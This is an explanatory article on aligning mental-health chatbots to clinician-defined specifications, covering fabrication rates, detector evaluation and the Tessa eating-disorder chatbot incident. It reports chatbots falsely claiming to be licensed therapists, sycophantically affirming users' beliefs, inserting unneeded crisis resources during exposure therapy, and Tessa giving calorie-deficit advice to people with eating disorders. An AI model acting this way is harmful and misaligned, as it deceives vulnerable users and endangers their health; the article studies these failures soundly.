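# Aligning Mental-Health Chatbots to Clinician-Defined Specifications to Prevent Fabricated Content

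## What is a clinician-defined specification for a chatbot?

A mental-health chatbot is a program that converses, usually in writing, with people about distress, symptoms or treatment. A clinician-defined specification is a written statement, set or approved by clinicians, of what the chatbot must, may and must not say or do.

Older chatbots had something like a specification built in. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA used fixed rules to turn key words from a message into open-ended questions, and many of its successors in health care chose among lines that people had written beforehand. Chatbots that run on a large language model compose new sentences for every message, so nobody has checked those sentences in advance. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of language-model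 users had turned to one for mental health.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model learns from a large collection of text to predict the next token, a unit roughly the size of a word. Chung, Dyer and Brocki (2023), in *Challenges of Large Language Models for Mental Health Counseling*, describe how a counselling chatbot's model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. It doesn't look anything up unless a developer adds a step for that, so a sentence about a nonexistent drug can have the same form as one about a real drug.

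Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that language models would produce false statements even if their training text contained no errors. Their proof uses the model to classify an equal mix of valid and false statements, labeling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of classification mistakes. A model can easily tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern to use for birthdays. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at the end of the first stage of training.

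Later training reduces such errors, but most popular language model tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues studied factual errors in language models generally, not in psychiatry, though the details of a rarely prescribed drug seem closer to arbitrary facts such as birthdays than to regular patterns such as spelling.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

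Fabricated content is a checkable statement, presented as fact, that has no basis in reality, in the approved sources or in the conversation. Much of the literature calls it hallucination. In an example from *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks which medication doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety. The reply contains an invented drug, "Anxiolyze-500", and an invented statistic, that over 80% of psychiatrists recommend it as first-line treatment. A false prognosis is also fabricated content. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) give the example "PTSD typically resolves within two weeks without treatment" and point out that it could keep a person with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from seeking care. The subject of a statement determines what to check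 it against. A remark about "your divorce" is fabricated if the user never mentioned one in the conversation, and a recommendation credited to a manual is fabricated if the manual doesn't contain it.

Researchers define hallucination in different ways. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) report that the field has no settled definition. They propose one that covers any unqualified statement a human expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified, so a true statement without a source can count. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) count clinically incorrect statements and made-up medical resources, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of fabrication. Rates from the two approaches would not be comparable.

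An omission occurs when a reply leaves out information that the situation required. Alongside their example of an invented drug, Hussain and colleagues describe a user who reports thoughts of self-harm and asks what to do. The chatbot suggests talking to a friend or a family member. Nothing in the reply is false, but it contains no crisis line, no question about immediate safety and no mention of a professional. Ni and colleagues found fabrication most often in answers about medication and omission most often in answers about crisis. A remedy for one can make the other worse, since a filter that deletes every doubtful sentence may well delete something the user needed.

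Bad advice is a separate problem, because a recommendation is not a statement of fact that can be checked. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD, the patient deliberately revisits the traumatic memory, and distress is part of the process. A chatbot that interrupts the exercise to calm the patient has given poor treatment, even though it has said nothing false.

Chatbots can also agree excessively with the user, which the literature calls sycophancy. Diel and colleagues attribute it to models that prioritize user satisfaction over accuracy and safety. Sycophancy can overlap with fabrication. If a user believes that his neighbours send him signals through the television and the chatbot confirms it, the reply is both sycophantic and fabricated, and an evaluator checking for fake drugs and statistics would probably miss it.

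### Four ways to write a specification

Clinicians can write the same requirement in different forms. Suppose a clinic wants its chatbot to stay out of decisions about medication. The wordings below are invented examples.

| Form | The requirement in that form | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Script | "If the user asks about medicines, explain that you cannot advise on them and ask who prescribes theirs. Then return to the sleep exercise." | Before the reply, as instructions; in some designs also during it |
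| Approved text | A leaflet with the sentence "Talk to your doctor before you stop an antidepressant", and an instruction to answer only from the leaflet | Before the reply, when the program fetches a passage; often again afterwards, as a comparison |
| List of rules | "A reply that names a medicine must not give a dose." | After the model has drafted a reply and before the user sees it |
| Training criteria | "Take marks off any practice conversation in which the chatbot recommends a medicine." | In training, before the chatbot meets a user |

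A script is dialogue content or instructions that experts write in advance, with rules for moving from one step to the next. Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller (2024), in *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents*, divide their script into sections, each with several tasks. In the first section, the chatbot greets the patient, asks for a name and answers questions, and it moves to the second when the patient has no more questions. At every turn, the system checks whether the current section is complete, chooses the next one if it is, and writes a reply from the current instructions. In one version, a single model does all this in one pass and records the check in a note hidden from the patient. Older rule-based chatbots send the scripted lines themselves as replies.

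Scripts suit psychotherapy because many treatments already come with manuals. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment in which people learn to notice unhelpful thoughts, question them and practise more balanced ways of thinking and acting. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that uses open questions and reflective listening to help people find their own reasons to change. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024) had experts write scripts that draw on both approaches for chatbots that encourage physical activity.

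In the second form, clinicians approve a knowledge base, the set of texts from which the chatbot is meant to take its statements, and leave the wording to the model. In *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025) made a knowledge base from a manual on schizophrenia for patients and their caregivers. Their GPT-4 chatbot requests a passage by name, receives it in the conversation and writes an answer that cites it. Other models then compare the answer with the cited passage.

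Waaler and colleagues had difficulty defining when a passage supports an answer. They first required every assertion to restate the manual or follow from it logically, but dropped this requirement because the manual is too informal. For example, "No one is to blame for schizophrenia" may be a claim about causes or an encouragement to be kind to oneself. Under their looser definition, a statement must follow from the source and fit its tone and intent, but common knowledge can link the two. The sentence "Physical activity can help you regulate your mood" would therefore support a reply that exercise could help with symptoms of depression, but not a reply that exercise can cure depression.

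A list of rules leaves both the sources and the wording open and sets limits on the result. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, work with four:

- A reply to a user in crisis, or in a conversation about self-harm, must include a recognised crisis resource.
- From moderate severity upwards, the reply must refer the user to a licensed professional.
- A reply may name a medicine but must not give a dose of it or instructions for taking it.
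- Where the context is self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

A guardrail enforces them. That is a component outside the main model that checks messages or replies and can change or block them. (The comparison step of Waaler and colleagues is a guardrail as well; the word describes a place in the system and doesn't imply any particular kind of specification.)

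The same project shows that "set or approved by clinicians" can cover different degrees of clinician involvement. The research team drafted the four checks from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them. The researchers set the policy for uncertain cases, and the clinicians agreed to keep it after seeing its drawbacks. Both parts meet the definition, but approving someone else's default is a weaker form of authorship than writing the rule.

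In the fourth form, developers use the criteria to train the model. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) takes a scale that supervisors already use to rate CBT therapists on eleven skills, each scored from 0 to 6, and adds four flags for unsafe behaviour. One language model plays the patient, another scores the finished conversation, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, no component checks individual replies against the criteria unless the developers add one.

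### Aligned with what?

Aligning a chatbot with a specification means making its behaviour match the specification. Adherence is how closely the behaviour matches, regardless of whether the chatbot's statements are true. Psychotherapy researchers, including Huang and colleagues, use the word more narrowly for whether a therapist delivers the components that the treatment calls for. They rate the skill of the delivery separately, as competence.

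Developers more often align models with other targets, such as human ratings, than with clinician-defined specifications. People compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Huang and colleagues consider ratings a poor guide to clinical quality. For example, asking directly about suicide may be good practice even if raters dislike it.

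Another target is a set of general principles. Lyu and colleagues observe that researchers and developers usually write these themselves, as a "constitution" for training or as the risk categories of a guardrail. Such principles have to suit every user, and BN and colleagues argue that they can do harm in therapy. They gave four language models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy and had a panel of three other language models (LLM judges) score the replies. The models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but three of the four fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness in the most severe cases. They calmed patients in the middle of the exercise, offered false reassurance and inserted crisis resources where the protocol didn't call for them.

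These scores measure adherence to a treatment protocol, not truth, and using them assumes that the chatbot should be delivering prolonged exposure. For someone alone at night with a general-purpose app, the crisis number may well be the right reply. A specification therefore has to state whether the chatbot is meant to deliver prolonged exposure or to serve as a general-purpose app.

### Approved, compliant, true

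Three properties of a reply are easy to confuse: it uses only approved content, it breaks no rules, and it is true. A reply can have any one of these without the others.

Going by their wording, the four rules of Lyu and colleagues would let a chatbot name a drug that does not exist. For example, a mildly worried user might ask what people take for anxiety, and the chatbot might reply, "Many people take Anxiolyze, which helps eight in ten of them. A psychiatrist can tell you whether it would suit you." Anxiolyze is not a real drug, but the reply passes all four rules because it gives no dose or instructions, it refers the user to a professional, and nothing in the exchange suggests a crisis, self-harm or an eating disorder. Lyu and colleagues did not test a case like this one, and they are explicit that a pass means only that a reply has met these particular checks.

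A true statement can just as easily break the specification. For example, a correct dose copied from a reliable handbook breaks the third rule. Approved content can also be false. If a leaflet is out of date, every reply that follows it faithfully will repeat its error. Compliant replies can also go beyond approved content. Waaler and colleagues let their chatbot make claims that are not in the manual if they are uncontroversial and relevant, provided that the chatbot states that the manual does not support them and encourages the user to verify them.

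A rule that the chatbot must say nothing false would be easy to write, but someone or something would still have to judge whether each draft is false, which is the original problem. The medication rule is practical because it can be checked by looking for a dose or an instruction in the reply. A knowledge base partly helps with truth by replacing the question of whether a claim is true with the narrower question of whether it follows from a particular passage. A reader can try to judge that without knowing much psychiatry, but the claim may still be false if the passage is wrong.

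Training criteria have the same gap as rules. None of the eleven skills or four safety flags that Huang and colleagues use covers whether the chatbot's factual statements are true, so a model could in principle improve on all of them and still fabricate as much as before.

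## What do mental-health chatbots make up, and how often?

Two 2026 studies by overlapping research teams found fabricated content in about 2% and 6.5% of chatbot replies about mental health. Both checked whether the replies were true, but not whether the chatbot followed a specification. Neither figure transfers easily to another chatbot, because each depends on what users asked, who checked the replies and what the checkers counted as fabricated.

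### Kinds of invention

The clearest real examples are claims to be a professional, and Hussain and colleagues quote three from the replies they collected. When one user asked about transcranial magnetic stimulation, which treats depression with magnetic pulses to the brain, the reply began "As a licensed mental health professional". Another user described anxiety, and the chatbot answered that it had worked with many people who had similar feelings. A third user, in existential distress, was advised to talk to a friend, a relative or a "mental health professional (like me)".

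Developers' instructions sometimes encourage this kind of invention. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) told each model they tested that it was a professional therapist giving support online. A model that then writes "as a therapist" is making a false statement because it is following its instructions.

Published cases of chatbots inventing drugs, statistics, diagnostic criteria or treatment steps are harder to find. Anxiolyze-500 is only an illustration, and so is the two-week prognosis for PTSD from BN and colleagues. They list false diagnostic criteria and invented treatment steps as risks but don't report observing any. A chatbot might, for example, say that major depression requires a month of symptoms, when the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, requires two weeks. Or it might add a phase that the manual for prolonged exposure doesn't contain.

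BN and colleagues propose testing whether a model can find clinical errors in generated therapy dialogues. Researchers would plant false DSM-5 criteria, wrong steps of prolonged exposure and made-up drug interactions in the dialogues, then check the model's answers against the DSM-5 and official treatment guidelines. They know of no existing benchmark that does this for therapy dialogue, so nobody can yet say how common each kind of error is.

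Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, classify errors across all of medicine. They count any misleading medical content as hallucination, which is broader than fabrication. One of their lists, organized by subject, covers conditions, medicines or procedures that the source doesn't support, events at the wrong time, and inconsistent facts. Another category covers faulty reasoning. For example, a chatbot might correctly list the symptoms of mania and then conclude from three bad nights that the user has bipolar disorder. Every general fact in that reply could be right, and a checker looking for fake drugs would miss the error.

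Kim and colleagues also adapt a harm scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). This seems useful for therapy chatbots because the same kind of invention can be trivial or dangerous. For example, a made-up licence matters little in an accurate paragraph about magnetic stimulation, but a great deal if it leads the user to cancel an appointment with a real psychiatrist.

### Counting false replies

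Hussain and colleagues built two overlapping tasks, one for fabrication and one for omission, from pairs of a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply. Of the 4,418 pairs in the fabrication task, 87 (1.97%) contained fabricated content. Of the 3,368 pairs in the omission task, 124 (3.68%) contained an omission. They describe the source only as an LLM-based chatbot, so the rates can't be attributed to a particular model.

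Three annotators judged each pair. They came from different groups: mental-health clinicians, health-care administrators, patients with a diagnosis, and caregivers. All three had to agree, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The team also filtered the pairs for quality. The 1.97% therefore comes from a filtered collection judged under a strict procedure, and a user's experience could be better or worse.

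To measure how well one person does alone, the team had 233 people label replies and scored their labels with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a person's flags that are correct. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the person flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect annotator has an F1 of 1. One who flags ten replies, five of them correctly, and misses five other fabrications scores 0.5 on precision, recall and F1.

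The team then removed everyone who scored below 0.2, which left 55 of the 233. Members of the general public averaged 0.667, patients 0.623, care partners 0.556, licensed providers 0.426 and researchers 0.406. The overall human baseline of 0.536 is the unweighted average of the five group scores.

That baseline overestimates what an ordinary annotator achieves, because removing the people with the lowest scores raises the average. Since 178 people scored under 0.2, the average for all 233 can't have been higher than about 0.29. But some of the 178 scored zero only because their batch contained no real cases to find, so we can't determine from these data how good a typical person is at this task.

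Hussain and colleagues suggest that patients and caregivers did better than clinicians because they have direct experience of mental-health difficulties. This may be so, but it doesn't explain why the general public came first, and the groups are small, with only nine licensed providers. Patients and caregivers also helped to set the reference labels, so a clinician who disagreed with the panel lost points even when right about the facts.

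### Expert ratings and model judges

Human checking is slow and expensive, so many developers use an LLM judge. Hussain and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each reply from 1 to 10 for fabrication and chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 score. The judge raised no false alarms but caught only 9.3% of the fabrications.

The paper reports the accuracy of LLM judges as 52% in its abstract and 54% in its introduction. Its results show that the second figure is correct, since GPT-4o-mini scored 54.6%. The 52.3% score is for SelfCheckGPT, a different method that looks for inconsistencies between several answers from the same model. The test data must have contained equal numbers of fabricated and sound replies, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. A judge that catches 9.3% of fabrications and passes every sound reply is 54.6% accurate only with that split.

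Newer judges are much more accurate than older ones but hardly better on other measures. GPT-5 was 93.6% accurate but found only 15.4% of the fabrications, and 85% of its flags were wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was 94.3% accurate and found 7.6% of the fabrications. These models could miss so many and still be this accurate only because fabrications are rare. A judge that approved all 4,418 pairs would be right 98% of the time.

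The replies with claimed licences suggest that some misses occur because a score for the whole reply can easily hide a single false clause at the beginning. For example, the judge gave the reply about magnetic stimulation a 2 out of 10 and correctly called it "mostly accurate".

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger comparison with experts. They took 100 questions from a public forum where therapists answer anonymous users, and compared answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source, for a total of 2,000 ratings by 100 people. On one item, they rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that the statements in the answer were correct. Llama 3.3 averaged 3.70, GPT-4 3.53, Gemini 3.52 and the therapists 2.92.

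The professionals evidently thought that most of what the models wrote was correct. But the average of 3.70 doesn't measure how often the models fabricated content, because either a few serious errors or slight doubts about many answers could produce it. The therapists' low score probably reflects more than factual accuracy, since raters also gave the therapists' answers the lowest overall quality score, 2.60 out of 5, and often complained of overgeneralisation and a dismissive tone.

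Li and colleagues then gave the same rating form to nine language models. The models often gave perfect or near-perfect marks for correctness, whatever the answer contained. When asked to copy out any incorrect sentences, most models found none of the ones that at least two professionals had marked. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that none of three newer models was reliable for grading the safety of mental-health conversations. That comparison relied on a single psychologist and concerned safety in general, so it is weaker evidence about fabrication.

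Fabrication and rule-breaking are easy to confuse, and the second part of *CounselBench* shows why it helps to count them separately. Ten professionals wrote 120 questions, 20 to provoke each of six failures. GPT-5 recommended specific medicines in 47% of its answers to the medication questions, while none of the other eight models exceeded 10%. Recommending a real medicine may break a clinician's rule, but it isn't fabrication. Unsupported assumptions about the user are closer to fabrication, and GPT-5 had the lowest rate of these, 15%, compared with 25% to 40% for the other models.

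### A detector made from narrower questions

Hussain and colleagues thought that judges failed because "is this a hallucination?" is too broad a question. They replaced it with questions in five groups:

- **Logical consistency:** the model extracts factual statements from the reply and looks for contradictions among them.
- **Entity verification:** it lists the named things and their relationships, and rates how likely each is to be made up.
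- **Factual accuracy:** it extracts checkable claims and rates them against established knowledge.
- **Linguistic uncertainty:** it rates hedging, vague wording and expressions of certainty.
- **Professional appropriateness:** it rates relevance, emotional tone and suitability for a therapeutic setting.

The team converted the answers into 15 numbers, added the LLM judge's two scores, one for fabrication and one for omission, and trained conventional statistical classifiers to predict the human labels from all 17. The best results they highlight on their own data are an F1 of 0.717 for fabrication, compared with 0.169 for GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and an F1 of 0.637 for omission.

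The F1 score of 0.717 comes from balanced data, although Hussain and colleagues describe these scores as results under realistic imbalance, meaning with fabrications as rare as in the full collection. The fabrication detector had a precision of 0.767, a recall of 0.673 and an accuracy of 0.751, which is possible only if nearly half the replies contain a fabrication. If 1.97% did, the same precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 99%. Hussain and colleagues also mention a balanced set of 174 replies elsewhere, which matches the 87 fabrications plus 87 sound replies.

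On a balanced set, a program that flags every reply has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The detector's F1 is only 0.05 higher. It also leaves most of the sound replies unflagged, so it is certainly better than flagging everything, but F1 shows this poorly. The claim that the detector matches individual humans also fails, because it compares scores from two different tasks. Some annotators saw no real cases at all, so their batches can't have been balanced.

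A simpler baseline raises a question about what the detector has learned. Hussain and colleagues trained a classifier on surface features such as the length of the reply, its punctuation and its hedging words, with no language model involved. It reached 0.661. Much of the signal thus seems to lie in how fabricated replies are written. None of the five groups of questions involves looking anything up, either. When the model rates whether a drug is real, it relies on its own training, which is also where the invented drug may have come from. (Filters that compare a reply with an approved source work differently.)

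The detector gave the first of the three claimed licences a 79% probability of being a fabrication, the second 100%, and the third, "(like me)", 0.05%. Hussain and colleagues attribute the miss to a low score from the judge and the hedged language of a reply to someone in distress. If they are right, the detector may be least reliable in some of the conversations where errors matter most.

### What happens when fabrications are rare

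If a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.72 were run on all 4,418 replies, it would flag about 72% of the fabrications and, wrongly, about 28% of the sound replies. On a balanced set, its F1 would be 0.72, about the same as that of Hussain and colleagues.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Sound reply | 1,213 | 3,118 | 4,331 |
| Total | 1,276 | 3,142 | 4,418 |

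Only 63 of the 1,276 alarms are correct, or about 5%. The F1 drops from 0.72 to 0.09, although the detector hasn't changed, because there are 50 times as many sound replies as fabrications. Even a modest error rate on the sound replies therefore produces far more false alarms than true ones.

The published detector has a somewhat lower sensitivity, 0.673, and its precision on balanced data implies a specificity of about 0.80. With those values, around 6% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at a sensitivity of 0.72, the detector would have to avoid flagging 98.6% of sound replies.

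Whether this matters depends on what happens to flagged replies. If the chatbot blocks them, it severely over-refuses, withholding 29% of all replies even though nearly all of the withheld ones were fine. If a human reviews them instead, the reviewer reads 1,276 replies rather than 4,418 and still finds 63 of the 87 fabrications. These numbers support Hussain and colleagues' recommendation of professional oversight, but a reviewer can't keep up with a live conversation if more than a quarter of the replies need reading first.

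### Why the rates don't compare

The available counts range from under 2% to almost a quarter.

| Source | Unit | Model | Rate of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues, own collection | Reply | Unnamed chatbot | 1.97% |
| Hussain and colleagues, public dataset | Reply | Unnamed | 24.4% |
| Ni and colleagues | Reply | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues (2025) | Sentence | Unnamed here | 1.47% |

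The last row gives a rate of 1.47% across 12,999 clinician-checked sentences, a figure BN and colleagues cite from Asgari and colleagues. The sentences came from medical text written by a language model, not from therapy dialogue. The rate looks lower than the 1.97% of Hussain and colleagues, but it counts sentences. If a reply has ten sentences, each with an independent 1.47% chance of being fabricated, about 14% of replies will contain at least one fabrication. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that number, but rates per sentence and per reply can still differ several-fold for equally reliable text.

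The choice of questions affects the fabrication rate at least as much. Ni and colleagues composed 2,075 prompts by combining a user's background, a topic, a situation and an emotional tone, then used GPT-4o to turn each combination into a message. Llama 3.3 fabricated something in 10.9% of its answers about medication, 2.2% of those about identity and self-perception, and none of the 98 about administrative and legal matters. An evaluator could therefore report almost any rate from 0% to 11% for the same model by choosing the topics. Omission rates varied even more, from 3.7% for questions about co-occurring conditions to 36.2% for questions about crisis and suicide.

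The wording of prompts also had an effect. Ni and colleagues compared fabricated answers with sound ones matched on the user's background, topic and tone, and found that the prompts that led to fabrication were longer and harder to read. The user's background made no detectable difference. Testing a chatbot with clear one-line questions may well understate how often it will fabricate in use, when most of the messages it receives will be long and tangled.

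Who appears to be asking also affects how many checkable claims a model makes. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, described the same cases to 41 models in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. When models mentioned two antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians and in 4 of 82 to caregivers and patients. A model that gives fewer doses has fewer chances to fabricate, so tests in a patient's voice could produce lower fabrication rates without the model being any more truthful.

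Finally, annotators apply different standards. Hussain and colleagues required three people from different backgrounds to agree, with an expert to break deadlocks. Ni and colleagues used three annotators and had a team of senior medical-informatics experts settle disputes. Neither procedure is wrong, but a panel that doesn't know a drug will miss a subtle error about its interactions.

These differences are typical of research on language models in mental health. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies, of which 37 used invented cases or simulations and only seven collected data as the interactions took place. The studies reported outcomes so inconsistently that the review could combine results from only eight, all on screening and diagnosis. GPT-4's pooled sensitivity was 0.83, but the prediction interval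 ran from 0.02 to 1.00, so a new study of the same kind could plausibly find almost any sensitivity. The review did not calculate a pooled rate of fabrication.

### Newer models

Most of these figures are for models that developers have since replaced. Two evaluations from the second half of 2026 cover much newer models, but neither counted fabrications.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 mental-health conversations it selected from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which OpenAI had physicians write scoring criteria. GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 17.6% of the available points, while Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each earned about 62%. In three model families, the newest release scored a little lower than the one before it.

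These scores measure how well a model meets the physicians' criteria. A model can lose points for a false statement or for leaving out a question or a warning, so the gain since GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't show that models fabricate less. The three language models that did the grading ranked the 20 candidates almost identically, but that doesn't show whether clinicians would agree with them.

*Curbside Chatbots* has the more promising data. Flathers and colleagues used a language model to extract every treatment or resource named in the study's 35,055 replies, 494,328 in all. They deliberately used no answer key, because experts disagree about which treatments suit which patients. About 40% of the names matched their lists of known medicines, therapies, procedures and digital tools. The rest were mainly drug classes, brand names missing from the lists, support organisations and laboratory tests.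 Any invented drug would be in that remainder. To check the extraction, human coders reviewed a sample and rejected about 1% of the names because they weren't treatments or resources, but nobody verified that each remaining item exists. The team plans to release all the replies on publication, so other researchers could look up the names and produce the first count of invented treatments across current models.

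## Do chatbots that speak only pre-written lines avoid the problem?

Chatbots that send only pre-written lines can't invent a drug or a statistic in the middle of a conversation. They can still send a false statement if its author made a mistake or if it doesn't fit the user who receives it. This limited protection ends if someone adds a component that writes new sentences, as happened with Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot.

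### How a stored line reaches the user

A rule-based chatbot classifies the user's message, follows a rule to the next branch of the conversation, and sends the line stored there. Woebot, an app launched in 2017 that taught CBT techniques, worked this way. Its maker, Woebot Health, compared the structure to a very complex decision tree. Staff writers wrote all the lines, and clinicians reviewed them. For clinical programmes, raters also scored how closely the whole set of lines matched the treatment.

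Such chatbots often use machine learning for the first step. For example, a user might write, "My boss hates me and I'll never get promoted." A classifier trained on labelled messages could file this under problems at work, and the chatbot might follow the rule for that category and reply, "It sounds like work is weighing on you. Is that right?" If the classifier chooses the wrong category, the user gets a line written for a different kind of message, but clinicians have still approved it.

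Some chatbots use much cruder detection. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that certain keywords made the chatbot Tessa open a crisis module or stop sending reminders. A separate algorithm sorted users' answers into positive, negative and unsure.

A clinician can read all the pre-written lines before release and remove any invented drug or wrong diagnostic criterion, whereas nobody can read everything a language model might say. But this review won't catch every bad conversation, because whether a line is suitable depends on the message it answers, and users can type anything.

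### What can still go wrong

An error in the stored text reaches every user who arrives at that branch, but one correction removes it for all of them. Lines that look harmless in the script but are wrong for a particular user are harder to find. Chan and colleagues looked for such lines by reading Tessa's transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. The transcripts included up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users.

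Many of the problems came from pre-written praise. Tessa asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves. One user replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another prompt asked when users had felt best about their bodies. One user wrote that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa praised her for remembering a moment of confidence. Tessa gave the same praise to a user who had never felt good about herself.

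For that last user, the line was also false, because it attributed to her a memory she had just said she didn't have. That counts as fabricated content, so a chatbot can fabricate even when all its lines are pre-written. It can't invent a new drug this way, but it can misdescribe the user.

The team replaced most of the praise with neutral lines. One user had given "Don't eat" as her goal for healthy eating, and Tessa had told her to pat herself on the back. The new version thanked users for thinking about the question, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it still didn't respond to the plan not to eat.

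Misunderstanding a user can be more dangerous. In 2018, the BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse* tried Woebot and another scripted chatbot, Wysa, with a test message in which a 12-year-old reported being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that this showed how much the user cared about connection. Neither chatbot advised seeking emergency help. When the tester told Wysa that they made themselves throw up and were looking forward to doing it again, it answered, "It's always nice to learn more about you and what makes you happy." Woebot's makers updated the software and restricted it to adults, and Wysa's makers promised an update.

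Tessa also made the opposite mistake. A user who wanted to avoid negative talk about her body wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations". The phrase "hurting myself" set off the crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts and then got stuck in a loop until she left.

None of this shows how often the chatbots give unsuitable replies. The BBC tried a handful of messages, and Chan and colleagues relied on their reviewers' judgment without a scoring guide or a check on whether reviewers agreed. They do report finding only several minor errors in about half of those comments (26,305 lines), which date from March 10, 2020 onward, after the team had made many changes. Repeated review seems to work well when the script is short and users' answers are fairly predictable.

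### Tessa before and after the upgrade

Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities built the chatbot Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. They designed it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but didn't have one. Tessa delivered an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, critical comments and exercise. In a trial, it reduced concerns about weight and shape, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*.

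The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team behind Tessa, told Michigan Public (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023) that all of the chatbot's responses were pre-programmed. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa wasn't truly rule-based, because an algorithm judged the tone of users' messages. They cite the reply about "great qualities" as evidence. But Chan and colleagues describe that reply as a standard response to the prompt, and they used the tone algorithm to fix it. An algorithm that only selects among stored replies can't write new ones, though it can select an unsuitable one.

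NEDA offered Tessa on its website from February 2022. A company called Cass, formerly X2AI, ran the software for free. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that an upgrade later that year included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI and so could write new answers. Rauws also confirmed in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the company had added AI to Tessa.

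In May 2023, news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline led many people to try its chatbot, Tessa. One was Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder for years. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023), it also suggested that she measure herself with skinfold calipers. When she replied that she had used calipers during her eating disorder, it suggested where to buy them. When the psychologist Alexis Conason told Tessa that she had an eating disorder, it still advised her to adopt a "safe daily calorie deficit". NEDA took the chatbot offline on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization her screenshots.

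The two organizations disagree about who approved the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told the charity about it and the charity would have refused. Rauws said the upgrade was part of the contract. The news reports don't quote the contract, so they don't show which account is correct.

They also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022, Tessa told Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over crisps. Rauws said the line was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. Both could be right if someone outside the research team added the line to the script. It would then be an example of bad stored text that the clinicians who designed the programme had never reviewed.

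The cause of the May 2023 replies is less certain than most retellings suggest. Fitzsimmons-Craft told CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?* that Cass had linked them to people pushing the question-and-answer feature, and that generative AI was her "best estimation" of what went wrong. Thompson told VentureBeat that Cass had reported unusual activity, possibly an attack by malicious actors or bots. But hostile messages can't make a closed system send a line that isn't stored in it, so if the original script contained no diet advice, as its builders maintain, someone or something must have added it.

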